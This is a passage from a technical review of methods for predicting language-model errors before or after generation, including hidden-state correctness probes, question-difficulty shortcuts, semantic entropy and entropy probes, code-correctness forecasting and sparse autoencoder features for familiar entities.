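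The source of the training answers seems to matter far more than the classifier's architecture. The mean-shift directions for the three datasets were nearly at right angles to one another, with an average cosine of about 0.12. In a small trial on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues applied the direction they had found on TruthfulQA's supplied answers to answers the model had written itself. The AUROC was 0.477, where 0.5 is chance. Training on a few thousand labelled answers from the operator's own system is therefore likely to improve a detector more than training any new architecture on answers from someone else's.

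## Predicting correctness from the question alone

A probe on the last token of the question predicts whether the answer will be correct before the model has written anything. It can therefore only detect properties of the question, or of the model's state after processing it, that correlate with correct answers. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) made the same kind of prediction but required training the entire model. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single direction in an unmodified model's hidden states predicts correctness fairly well for factual questions.

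### A direction learned from trivia

The researchers gave each model three example questions with answers, followed by a new question, and stored the hidden state of the new question's final token at a range of layers. The model then wrote its answer, always choosing the most probable token, and software marked it against the reference answer. This sorts the stored hidden states into two groups, one from questions the model went on to answer correctly and one from questions it got wrong. The direction w is the difference between the averages of the two groups, as in the first section. A new question with hidden state h gets

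score = (h − m)·w / |w|,

where m is the point halfway between the averages and |w| is the length of w. A positive score puts the question on the side of the right answers. The score is a distance, not a probability.

They computed the direction from TriviaQA questions, after setting aside 10,000 of them to choose the layer. They then applied it unchanged to five other question sets, which covered the birth years of notable people, the countries of cities, the winners of Olympic gold medals, simple sums ("What is 5 plus 2?") and GSM8K word problems. The table gives the AUROC for each.

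| Model | Layer used | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 of 32 | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 of 80 | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22 of 28 | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 44 of 64 | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
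| Mistral 7B | 16 of 32 | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 18 of 36 | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

Training took little data. With 160 TriviaQA questions the direction already worked reasonably well, and with 2,560 it matched the result from all 48,540.

In every model the AUROC was low in the early layers and levelled off about halfway through. The exact layer still mattered for transfer. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the direction at layer 76 scored 0.835 on sums and 0.499 on GSM8K, while at layer 32 it scored 0.979 and 0.625. Finding layer 32 required labelled answers from the new datasets, so an operator could not count on the higher figures. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a layer by averaging probe scores over all of them. This beat a single layer chosen on the training data, and learning a separate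 weight for each layer added less than 0.01 to the AUROC. But that comparison used true and false statements supplied in the prompt. Only the paper's TruthfulQA test concerns answers that the models went on to write.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also asked each model how likely it was to get the question right, from 0 to 100 per cent. On TriviaQA, this stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.64. The direction did better in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. Two of the three exceptions involve the largest model, whose stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.913 on sums.

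A stronger baseline was an assessor, a predictor that sees only the text of the question. The researchers used a commercial embedding model to represent each question's meaning as a list of 3,072 numbers, then trained a classifier on these lists to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. On held-out TriviaQA questions, an assessor built from boosted decision trees scored 0.834 to 0.898, beating the direction on all six models by 0.03 to 0.11. Some of that lead may come from the classifier, since the direction is computed by subtracting two averages, which is a very crude method. Even so, these results don't show that an operator needs the hidden states to predict correctness on the kind of question used for training.

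The direction usually did better on the other factual datasets. It led the better of stated confidence and a logistic-regression assessor by 0.06 to 0.12 on birth years and by 0.07 to 0.22 on cities. The paper's text gives 10 to 22 points for birth years, which is more than its results table shows. On medals, the direction led by more than 0.06 only for the 70-billion-parameter model, and for Qwen the assessor was ahead. The assessors had apparently learned which kinds of trivia question each model gets wrong, which was of limited use for other questions.

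Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer. Questions that got this reply were at the far negative end of the direction, beyond those that the model attempted and got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction also represents confidence. Their method partly creates this link, because they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they computed the direction. Still, the highest-scoring questions also seem to reflect confidence. For Mistral 7B, these included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which the model got right. The question about A. A. Milne, also a familiar name, scored high too, but the model answered 1892 instead of 1882.

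### Where the direction stops working

The direction learned from trivia transferred well to sums but not to GSM8K, so the usual description of the GSM8K result as a failure to transfer to mathematics is too broad. In one GSM8K problem, someone sells clips to her friends. Nothing in the question is obscure, but answering it requires carrying out several steps correctly, and a direction learned from trivia has no obvious reason to predict whether the model will do that. The hidden states did contain some information about success on GSM8K, since a direction computed from GSM8K itself classified 65 to 67 per cent of its questions correctly, where guessing would apparently give 50.

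The models also answered only 10.7 to 44.3 per cent of the GSM8K problems correctly, far below what models of this size score when they write out their working, so they were probably answering with little or no written working. The result may not apply to models that reason at length before answering, which a later section covers.

Cut-offs transferred worse than rankings. For Ministral 8B, the direction fitted to TriviaQA ranked city questions well, with an AUROC of 0.840. But with the TriviaQA cut-off, it classified them no better than guessing, at 0.500, while a direction and cut-off fitted to city questions reached 0.774. Nearly all the city questions must have fallen on the same side of the TriviaQA cut-off.

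### What the wording gives away

These results don't establish what the direction represents. It could be something specific to the model, such as whether it can retrieve the fact, or it could just as well be how hard the question is for language models in general. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) argue that published hallucination-prediction scores depend heavily on the question alone.

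A probe can use several shortcuts to predict from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. In ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, Llama-3-8B gets nearly everything right in some domains and nearly everything wrong in others, so recognising the domain is enough to predict correctness well. Questions that offer two options are easier than open ones because a guess is right half the time. Some reference answers are also incomplete. For example, one dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so another correct answer is marked wrong. A probe can learn which kinds of question tend to have incomplete reference answers.

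To estimate the combined effect, the researchers trained a classifier on the output of a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, too small to hold much factual knowledge. The classifier predicted Llama-3-8B's correctness from the question's text alone, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets. The researchers then removed two-option questions where they could, or split the data so that training and test questions came from different domains, and compared the encoder with a probe on Llama's hidden states. The last column of the table shows a third predictor, which uses the probabilities Llama assigned to the most likely first tokens when told to answer in one word.

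| Dataset | Small text encoder | Probe on hidden states | One-word confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.692 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.731 |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.684 | 0.806 | 0.777 |
| HotpotQA, no two-option questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.738 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.721 |
| Mintaka, no two-option questions and new domains | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.755 |

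Removing the shortcuts lowered the probe's score by up to 0.18, so the objection is sound. But the text encoder lost more than the probe on ParaRel and HotpotQA, and the probe's lead over it grew on all three datasets. Seo and colleagues treat that lead as the contribution of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. It is better read as an upper limit on that contribution, because a tiny encoder contains little information about which people and places are well known, while any large language model contains much more. Subtracting the encoder's score from the probe's therefore counts the effect of fame as self-awareness, even though fame is a property of the question rather than of the particular model.

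The last column matters more to an operator. Once the shortcuts were removed, one-word confidence beat the probe on all three datasets, and did so again with a 70-billion-parameter Llama. It needs no training on thousands of hidden-state numbers and takes only one run over the question. On a dataset that required long explanations it was much weaker, scoring 0.62 for the smaller model.

### Whether another model can make the same forecast

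A second large model is a fairer comparison than a tiny encoder, because it has also learned who is famous. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether a model would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Fine-tuning changes the predicting model's own weights, so these are not probes. From the question alone, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6 per cent accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 per cent. The two were also about equally accurate at predicting Qwen's correctness. The researchers conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

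Those two percentages are weak evidence for it. Llama3-70B answers 78.3 per cent of MMLU questions correctly, so predicting success every time would be about as accurate as either model. Two models that do no better than that will have similar accuracy regardless of what information is available to them.

Xiao and colleagues trained one predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. Given only the question, it was 2 percentage points more accurate than predictors each trained on one model's record. The other models' failures would not have helped if every model failed in its own way, so the models must share much of what makes a question hard.

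Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, accept that models tend to fail on the same questions and point out that this could hide self-knowledge. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions, and two forecasters predict which ones A will get right. One assumes that A will succeed and fail on the same questions as B. The other uses a signal from inside A that is correct 80 per cent of the time.

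| Outcome | Questions | Correct forecasts from B's results | Correct forecasts from A's own signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 30 | 24 |
| Only A right | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Only B right | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| All questions | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Access to A's internals helps on the 20 questions where the models differ. The forecaster with access scores 16 on those questions and the other scores 0, although both score 80 on the full set. A forecaster that knew only how hard each question was would do no better than chance on those 20, because one model gets each of them right and the other gets it wrong, which makes them all look equally hard.

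The researchers ran this test with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The factual questions came from Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and the mathematical problems from MATH and GSM1K. The researchers left out HotpotQA's supporting documents so that the models had to rely on memory. For each model, they trained logistic regressions to predict its correctness from its own hidden states at the end of the question, from those of the other two models, and from those of an 8-billion-parameter embedding model. They trained every probe on all kinds of question but tested it only on disagreements. A probe trained only on disagreements could have learned to predict the other model's success and reverse that prediction.

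On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states generally predicted its correctness no better than another model's did. Gemma's hidden states were slightly better than the others at predicting Gemma's success on factual questions, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting Qwen's and Llama's success, which suggests that Gemma represents questions well. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and about 75 per cent of mathematical ones.

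Where models disagreed, a model's own hidden states predicted correctness better than the best outside source in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, by about 5 per cent. The advantage was absent in the early layers, appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the model, and then grew. That would fit a signal that builds up as the model retrieves a fact. There was no advantage in mathematics. The difference stayed close to zero at every depth on MATH, and the outside sources were usually better on GSM1K, though each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems there. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a mathematical problem's difficulty depends largely on its structure, which any model can pick up.

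The 5 per cent is a share of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score, and the lead in AUROC is smaller. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model added as another outside source, the lead averaged over layers was 0.015 to 0.034, and seven of the nine results stayed statistically significant. At the best layer, the lead was 0.030 to 0.081. These leads and the corresponding percentages imply that, on factual disagreements, the outside probes score roughly 0.48 to 0.55 even at the best layer, and the model's own probes 0.53 to 0.59. This is evidence of self-knowledge, but it predicts correctness little better than chance on the questions where it would make a difference. Kadavath and colleagues found much the same in 2022, when each of their two models was only slightly more confident on the questions that it alone got right.

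The method of selection may also exaggerate the result. If Gemma's hidden states contain a signal about Gemma's own success, that signal gives the wrong prediction for Llama on every question where only one of the two models is correct. Part of the lead could then come from this signal making the outside probe worse, which would not help someone using Llama's probe. Ashuach and colleagues respond to a different objection, that disagreements are simply harder questions, by arguing that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the outside probes lost more. A misleading signal would also produce that pattern. If it explains part of the lead, hidden states still hold information specific to one model, but less than the lead suggests.

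### Familiar names and particular facts

Ashuach and colleagues also tested which parts of a question the probes depend on. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, put these into a bare sentence of the form "This text discusses…", and trained probes on the resulting hidden states to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. These probes kept 54 per cent of the above-chance performance on Mintaka, 75 per cent on TriviaQA, 74 per cent on HotpotQA and 76 per cent on MATH. On GSM1K the AUROC fell to about 0.49.

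For factual questions, a good part of the forecast depends on which people, places and things the question mentions, regardless of what it asks about them. That explains Milne's high score. It is also a limitation, because models often recall some facts about a person and not others. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) introduced a dataset of facts about football players, films, cities and songs. Gemma 2 2B recalled at least one fact and missed at least one for 1,865 of the 3,669 names.

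Linear probes on the incomplete statement, before the model supplied the missing fact, predicted whether the model would be correct with an AUROC of 0.896 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.903 for Gemma 2 9B. The signal was strongest in the middle layers. In Pythia, an older model family, the AUROC was close to chance at 70 million parameters (0.551) and reached 0.846 at 12 billion.

These scores are high, but the task is easier than predicting whether an answer will be right. Tamoyan and colleagues counted a fact as known if most of the correct tokens were among the model's 500 likeliest choices, and as forgotten if most were in the bottom 30 per cent of its vocabulary. They excluded the facts in between, which would be the hardest to predict. The scores also pool all names, so a probe could achieve most of its score by recognising obscure ones. A test confined to the 1,865 mixed cases would be more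 informative about particular facts.

### Forecasting whether a program will work

Programming tasks provide clean labels because a program either passes its tests or fails them. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 444 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and stored the hidden state at the end of each prompt. The model's first attempt passed on 178 of them. A logistic regression on the hidden states predicted which attempts would pass with an AUROC of 0.881, averaged over 50 random splits. For each split, Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training tasks.

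The main control was for prompt length, which alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. More flexible models, including a random forest and a small neural network, did no better using length alone. Di Cicco fitted a straight line to predict each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from the number of tokens in the prompt, and subtracted the predictions. The probe still reached 0.842, which rules out length as the main explanation for its performance.

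Problem difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation, and the study does not test it. LiveCodeBench sorts its problems into easy, medium and hard, so a probe that recognised only the difficulty level would presumably do fairly well. Testing this would mean comparing the probe with those three labels, with a classifier on the problem's text, and with another model's hidden states. The probe may also partly predict which problems need a longer reply, because Di Cicco cut off every attempt after 1,024 tokens. The same could have happened with Kirin's GSM8K answers. Di Cicco's reported margin of ±0.008 comes from re-splitting the same 444 tasks, so it does not measure how much the result would change with other tasks or another model.

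In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested predictors that run after Qwen3-Coder-30B or gpt-oss-20b has written a program. The predictors transferred fairly well between LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, whose tasks are closer to everyday programming, largely because they identified problems on which the model tends to fail. They were poor at ranking several programs written for the same problem. If predictors given the program depend this much on the problem's difficulty, a probe given only the prompt very likely does too.

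The forecast could still be useful. When the model's first attempt failed, Di Cicco gave it its own code and the error message and let it try up to four more times. It repaired only 20 of the 266 failures, 14 of them on the first retry. For a model like this, predicting failure early would avoid several retries that rarely succeed.

### What a user needs from a warning

A warning that picks out the questions a model usually gets wrong is useful to someone who only wants to know when to be careful, whether it reflects the model's self-knowledge or the difficulty of the questions. If it reflects difficulty, a text classifier or an open model can produce the warning for a closed commercial service, whose hidden states are inaccessible, before anyone pays for an answer.

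Why a predictor works matters more when the questions change. Learning that a model is weak in history doesn't help a predictor on chemistry questions, and the results on ParaRel show how much performance can drop. Hidden states held up better than text assessors on new kinds of factual question, which is the best argument for using them. Any predictor still needs some labelled examples from its new setting. Xiao and colleagues moved their general predictor from MMLU to TriviaQA, using a version that also takes the answer as input. Its AUROC of 0.896 matched that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its expected calibration error was 0.105 instead of 0.023. Recalibrating it on 5 per cent of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031.

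Self-knowledge matters when a user has several similar models and wants to send each question to one that will answer it correctly. Switching between two such models can help only on questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong, and on those questions the probes score between 0.53 and 0.59. A warning based on the question alone is better suited to deciding when to turn to a person or a much stronger model.

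A predictor that uses only the question gives the same score to every answer the model might write. If the model answers correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, the user has to examine the answers to tell which is correct.

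## Probes trained to estimate semantic entropy

If a model's answer to a question changes from one run to the next, the answer may be wrong. Asking the question several times shows how much the answers disagree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) measures this disagreement with semantic entropy, which predicts errors fairly well but needs about ten extra answers per question. Semantic entropy probes are trained to estimate the same quantity from the hidden states of a single run.

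### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Farquhar and colleagues focused on one kind of hallucination, which they call confabulation. A confabulated claim is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that irrelevant details such as the random seed can change it. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers correctly with KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly with KRAS G12D.

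Variation in wording is a poor guide to this, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with one meaning. Semantic entropy avoids the problem in three steps. The model first writes ten answers, with enough randomness that it doesn't always pick the most probable token. Software then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other, given the question, and a second language model (GPT-3.5 in the main experiments) judges the entailment. The last step computes

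H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of a group and the sum runs over all groups. In the full version, p comes from the probabilities the model gave to the sampled texts. In a simpler "discrete" version, p is just the group's share of the samples. The two performed about equally well, and the discrete version also works with text-only services.

Suppose a model answers ten times that the capital of a state is some city, and seven answers name Hartford, two New Haven and one Bridgeport. Then

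H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

a nat being the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten answers name Hartford, p is 1 and H is 0. Ten different cities would give ln 10, or 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. The formula makes no use of which city is right, so H would still be 0.80 if seven answers named New Haven and only two Hartford.

Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. Llama 2 Chat 70B gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others. The software treated these as two meanings and flagged a probable confabulation, although the difference hardly mattered.

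Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five datasets and six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. It predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings, 0.698 for a version of P(True) that showed the model its own sampled answers, and 0.687 for a correctness probe fitted by logistic regression to the final hidden state.

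They also conclude from the last figure that confabulations must make up a large part of all errors, because a correctness probe can in principle detect any kind of error and still did worse than semantic entropy. But they trained their probe on only 400 questions per dataset, and a better one might not have done worse. When Phillips and colleagues later tested both methods on TriviaQA, a correctness probe beat semantic entropy on Qwen3 4B, by 0.888 to 0.844, and tied with it on Gemma 3 4B. Semantic entropy was ahead by about 0.07 on Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B.

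### The cost of sampling

Computing semantic entropy requires ten more answers to every query, then entailment judgements to group them by meaning. The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, checking entailment in both directions. This takes 9 comparisons if all ten answers have the same meaning and 45 if they all have different meanings. Generating the answers in parallel can shorten the user's wait, but it doesn't reduce the total computation.

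One way to reduce the computation is to use fewer samples, but the discrete formula handles small samples badly. A single answer, for example, always gives an entropy of zero. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) instead keep a probability distribution over the unknown true probabilities of the meanings. They update this distribution after each sample and report the average entropy under it.

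They also use the probability of each sampled answer, which the model computes anyway. A meaning's probability is at least the sum of the probabilities of the distinct sampled answers that express it. Suppose the first answer has a probability of 0.9 and the question allows at most five meanings. The other four meanings share at most 0.1, so the entropy cannot exceed 0.46 nats, whereas without this information it could be as high as 1.61. The estimate can therefore be useful after only one answer. Sampling continues until the estimate is precise enough, so easy cases need few answers.

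On average across datasets, the method needed 41 per cent fewer samples than Farquhar and colleagues' to detect errors equally well, so it still needs about six answers where theirs used ten.

### Training on high and low entropy

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) estimate semantic entropy with a probe that requires sampling multiple answers only during training. For each training question, the model generates its most probable answer, and the researchers store the hidden states. They then sample ten more answers from the model and compute the discrete semantic entropy of those answers. Finally, they train a logistic regression to predict from the hidden states whether the entropy is high or low.

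The procedure chooses the cut-off between high and low entropy that minimizes the total squared distance between each question's entropy and its group's average. For five questions with entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.80, 1.61 and 1.83, the best cut-off lies between 0.80 and 1.61, where the squared distances add up to 0.35. The next best, between 0.33 and 0.80, gives 0.64. The 7–2–1 split from the earlier example, with an entropy of 0.80, would therefore get the same "low" label as ten identical answers. The trained probe may recover some of this gradation, because logistic regression outputs a probability.

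Nobody has to mark answers right or wrong to train these probes, so an operator could use queries from their own users, including questions without known answers. Creating the labels does take computation. For short answers, Kossen and colleagues used 2,000 training questions, which required sampling 20,000 answers, but an operator has to do this only once.

Kossen and colleagues read the hidden states of every layer at the last token of the question and at the last token of the answer. The AUROC was only slightly lower at the end of the question. With short answers of about 15 characters, the later layers generally worked best, and the AUROC for predicting whether semantic entropy was high or low reached 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. With full sentences of about 100 characters, the best layer was more often in the middle. They suggest that the last layers mostly predict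 the next token, which in a sentence often has little to do with the answer's meaning.

Some of that performance comes from the form of the question. On the biomedical question set BioASQ, the probe for Llama-2-7B scored very highly even in the early layers. Many BioASQ questions are yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for answers with different meanings, so the probe can predict low entropy just by recognising the question type. In Seo and colleagues' tests, two-option questions gave correctness probes a similar shortcut.

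Another experiment gives better evidence that the probe tracks uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B the same TriviaQA questions again, but added a passage that made the answer easy to find. The model's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 per cent and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy, which had been around 0.9 for most questions, also fell, even though the probe had not been trained on prompts with passages. An irrelevant passage of the same length would have been a useful control, since an unfamiliar prompt format might lower the predicted probability by itself.

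### Predicting errors on familiar kinds of question

An operator wants to predict errors, and semantic entropy is only a proxy for them. When Kossen and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same dataset, entropy probes and correctness probes predicted errors about equally well. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.020 in favour of the correctness probe to 0.028 in favour of the entropy probe. Full semantic entropy predicted errors better than the entropy probes did.

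Phillips, Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), using newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Ministral and SmolLM3 families. They used 4,000 training questions per dataset and 32 samples per question. The table gives the average AUROC over the models.

| Predictor | TriviaQA | MMLU, open-ended questions | Computation per query |
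|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.804 | 0.663 | 32 answers and up to about 1,000 entailment judgements |
| Entropy probe | 0.759 | 0.628 | one run over the question |
| Correctness probe | 0.771 | 0.679 | one run over the question |
| Semantic self-distillation | 0.708 | 0.623 | one run over the question |

The entropy probe achieves roughly four-fifths of semantic entropy's improvement over guessing, with a tiny fraction of the compute. But the correctness probe needs no more compute and scores slightly higher on both datasets. On MMLU it also beats full semantic entropy, which performs poorly there. MMLU questions require more reasoning than trivia, and earlier work found that disagreement in meaning is less informative on such tasks. An operator who has a few thousand answers to relevant questions, labeled as correct or incorrect, therefore has little reason to prefer an entropy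 probe.

The last row shows the method that Phillips and colleagues propose. An embedding model turns each sampled answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small network learns to predict the distribution of these lists from the question's hidden state. Unlike an entropy probe that reads only the question, the network can rate a particular answer as well as the question. It predicted errors no better than the simpler entropy probe did.

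### The claim of better transfer

Kossen and colleagues' main evidence for entropy probes comes from tests on unfamiliar questions. They trained each probe on one of four datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ Open) and tested it on the others, although one figure caption describes training on three and testing on the fourth. The entropy probe outperformed the correctness probe for every model.

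| Model | Length of answers | Average lead of entropy probe in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | short | 0.105 |
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) | short | 0.099 |
| Llama-2-7B | short | 0.077 |
| Llama-2-70B | short | 0.079 |
| Llama-2-70B | sentence | 0.022 |
| Llama-3-70B | sentence | 0.062 |

They offer two explanations. The first is that semantic entropy is a property of the model, so the hidden states should reflect it more directly than they reflect correctness, which also depends on outside facts and noisy marking. They support this with the finding that probes trained and tested on the same dataset predicted the entropy label better than the correctness label. The second is that a correctness probe may learn patterns specific to its training set, such as which subjects the model is weak in, which don't help on other datasets.

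Both are plausible, and correctness probes do often transfer badly. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) reports that a hidden-state probe's AUROC, averaged over several models and datasets, fell from 0.87 on familiar data to 0.62 on unfamiliar data. But the 2024 comparison may have put the correctness probe at a disadvantage. Software marked short answers crudely, by counting the words they shared with a reference answer. GPT-4 or GPT-4o marked sentence-length answers, and on those the entropy probe's lead with Llama-2-70B was much smaller. Better labels could explain the smaller lead, but the length of the answers and the selection of the entropy probe's training examples also changed.

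Overfitting may also have contributed to the correctness probes' poor transfer. Each probe took in five layers at once, which for Llama-2-70B makes 40,960 numbers per answer, and was trained on at most 2,000 examples with a default penalty on large weights. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes memorised their training data under similar conditions. Both kinds of probe faced this problem, but memorising noisy correctness labels probably does more damage than memorising cleaner entropy labels. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' much cruder correctness probe transferred fairly well from trivia to some other kinds of factual question, so training on correctness does not always lead to poor transfer.

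Entropy probes have not always performed well in later tests. Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured AUROCs of only 0.49 to 0.67 for them on Llama-3.3-70B, although four of their six datasets supplied answers that the model had not written. Four of the six researchers who developed entropy probes also returned to predicting factuality directly, in long answers, in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues). The 2024 result is a good reason to try an entropy probe when no answers marked for correctness are available, but it is weaker evidence that entropy is the better target when they are.

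### Errors that never vary

Semantic entropy measures inconsistency, so it cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. If all ten answers name New Haven, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten correctly named Hartford. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover such cases. A probe trained on entropy has the same limitation, because the New Haven question is labeled "low" in its training data. More training data would only help the probe reproduce that label.

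Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's default answer, and as inconsistent otherwise. On four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, semantic entropy distinguished inconsistent errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54.

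The second range follows almost entirely from the definition. Suppose every wrong answer in the test has zero entropy, and so do 80 per cent of the right ones. No right answer can then have lower entropy than a wrong one. When right answers are paired with wrong ones, 80 per cent of the pairs tie and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If newer models follow this pattern, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of their errors. The self-consistent counts may be somewhat high because the researchers sampled with less randomness than Farquhar and colleagues did, and some of these wrong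 answers would probably vary under Farquhar and colleagues' settings.

An error that a model repeats consistently may still be detectable in its hidden states. Tan and colleagues also trained correctness probes on one of their two datasets and tested them on the other. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors, which is lower than the 0.86 to 0.92 they reached on inconsistent errors but well above chance. This supports combining correctness probes with semantic entropy estimates when deciding whether to release an answer.

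## Features that mark an entity as known or unknown

Ashuach and colleagues found that probes on factual questions depend heavily on which people and places the question mentions. A probe's score does not show whether the model uses that information when it answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for the part of the hidden state that marks a name as familiar, then changed that part and observed what the model did.

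### Splitting a hidden state into features

A hidden state mixes many kinds of information in the same few thousand numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites it as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ.

Here h is the hidden state, b is a fixed offset, and each d is a direction with as many numbers as h. Each a is the strength of one direction, and nearly all of them are zero for any given token. Researchers call such a direction a feature, and a feature is active when its strength is above zero. The network computes each strength with a weighted sum and a threshold:

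aⱼ = zⱼ if zⱼ > θⱼ, and 0 otherwise, where zⱼ = eⱼ·h + cⱼ.

Training adjusts the dictionary, the weights e, the offsets and the thresholds θ to minimise

|h − rebuilt h|² + λ × (number of active features).

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few features, with λ setting the balance.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The state (1.2, 1.6) can be written as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or as twice the third, which takes one feature instead of two. If the weights e equal the directions and the offsets are zero, the weighted sums are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so a threshold of 1.8 leaves only the third feature active.

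Real dictionaries are much larger. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used one with 131,072 directions for the 3,584 numbers in a hidden state of Gemma-2-9B, and about 30 were active for a typical token. Training doesn't specify what any feature should represent, so researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. The label is their interpretation and may be wrong.

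The dictionary also makes it possible to intervene. Steering adds a multiple of one direction to the hidden state while the model runs,

new h = h + αd,

and leaves the rest of the model as it was. If the output changes in the expected way, the direction can influence that behaviour, which a correlation alone could not establish.

### Finding features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues took 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B complete statements about each one, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped names with exactly one right answer.

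They say these labels are rough, since a model can correctly guess a fact about a name that wasn't in its training data. Each label also covers the name as a whole rather than individual facts about it. A film counts as known if the model gets its director and genre right but its screenwriter, release date and running time wrong. Such mixed cases were common in Tamoyan and colleagues' dataset.

For each feature, the researchers counted how often it was active at the last token of a name:

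score = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active.

They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. They then ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name. In a made-up example, a feature that scored 0.80 on players and 0.10 on songs would be ranked by the 0.10. They also excluded any feature active on more than 2 per cent of tokens in ordinary text.

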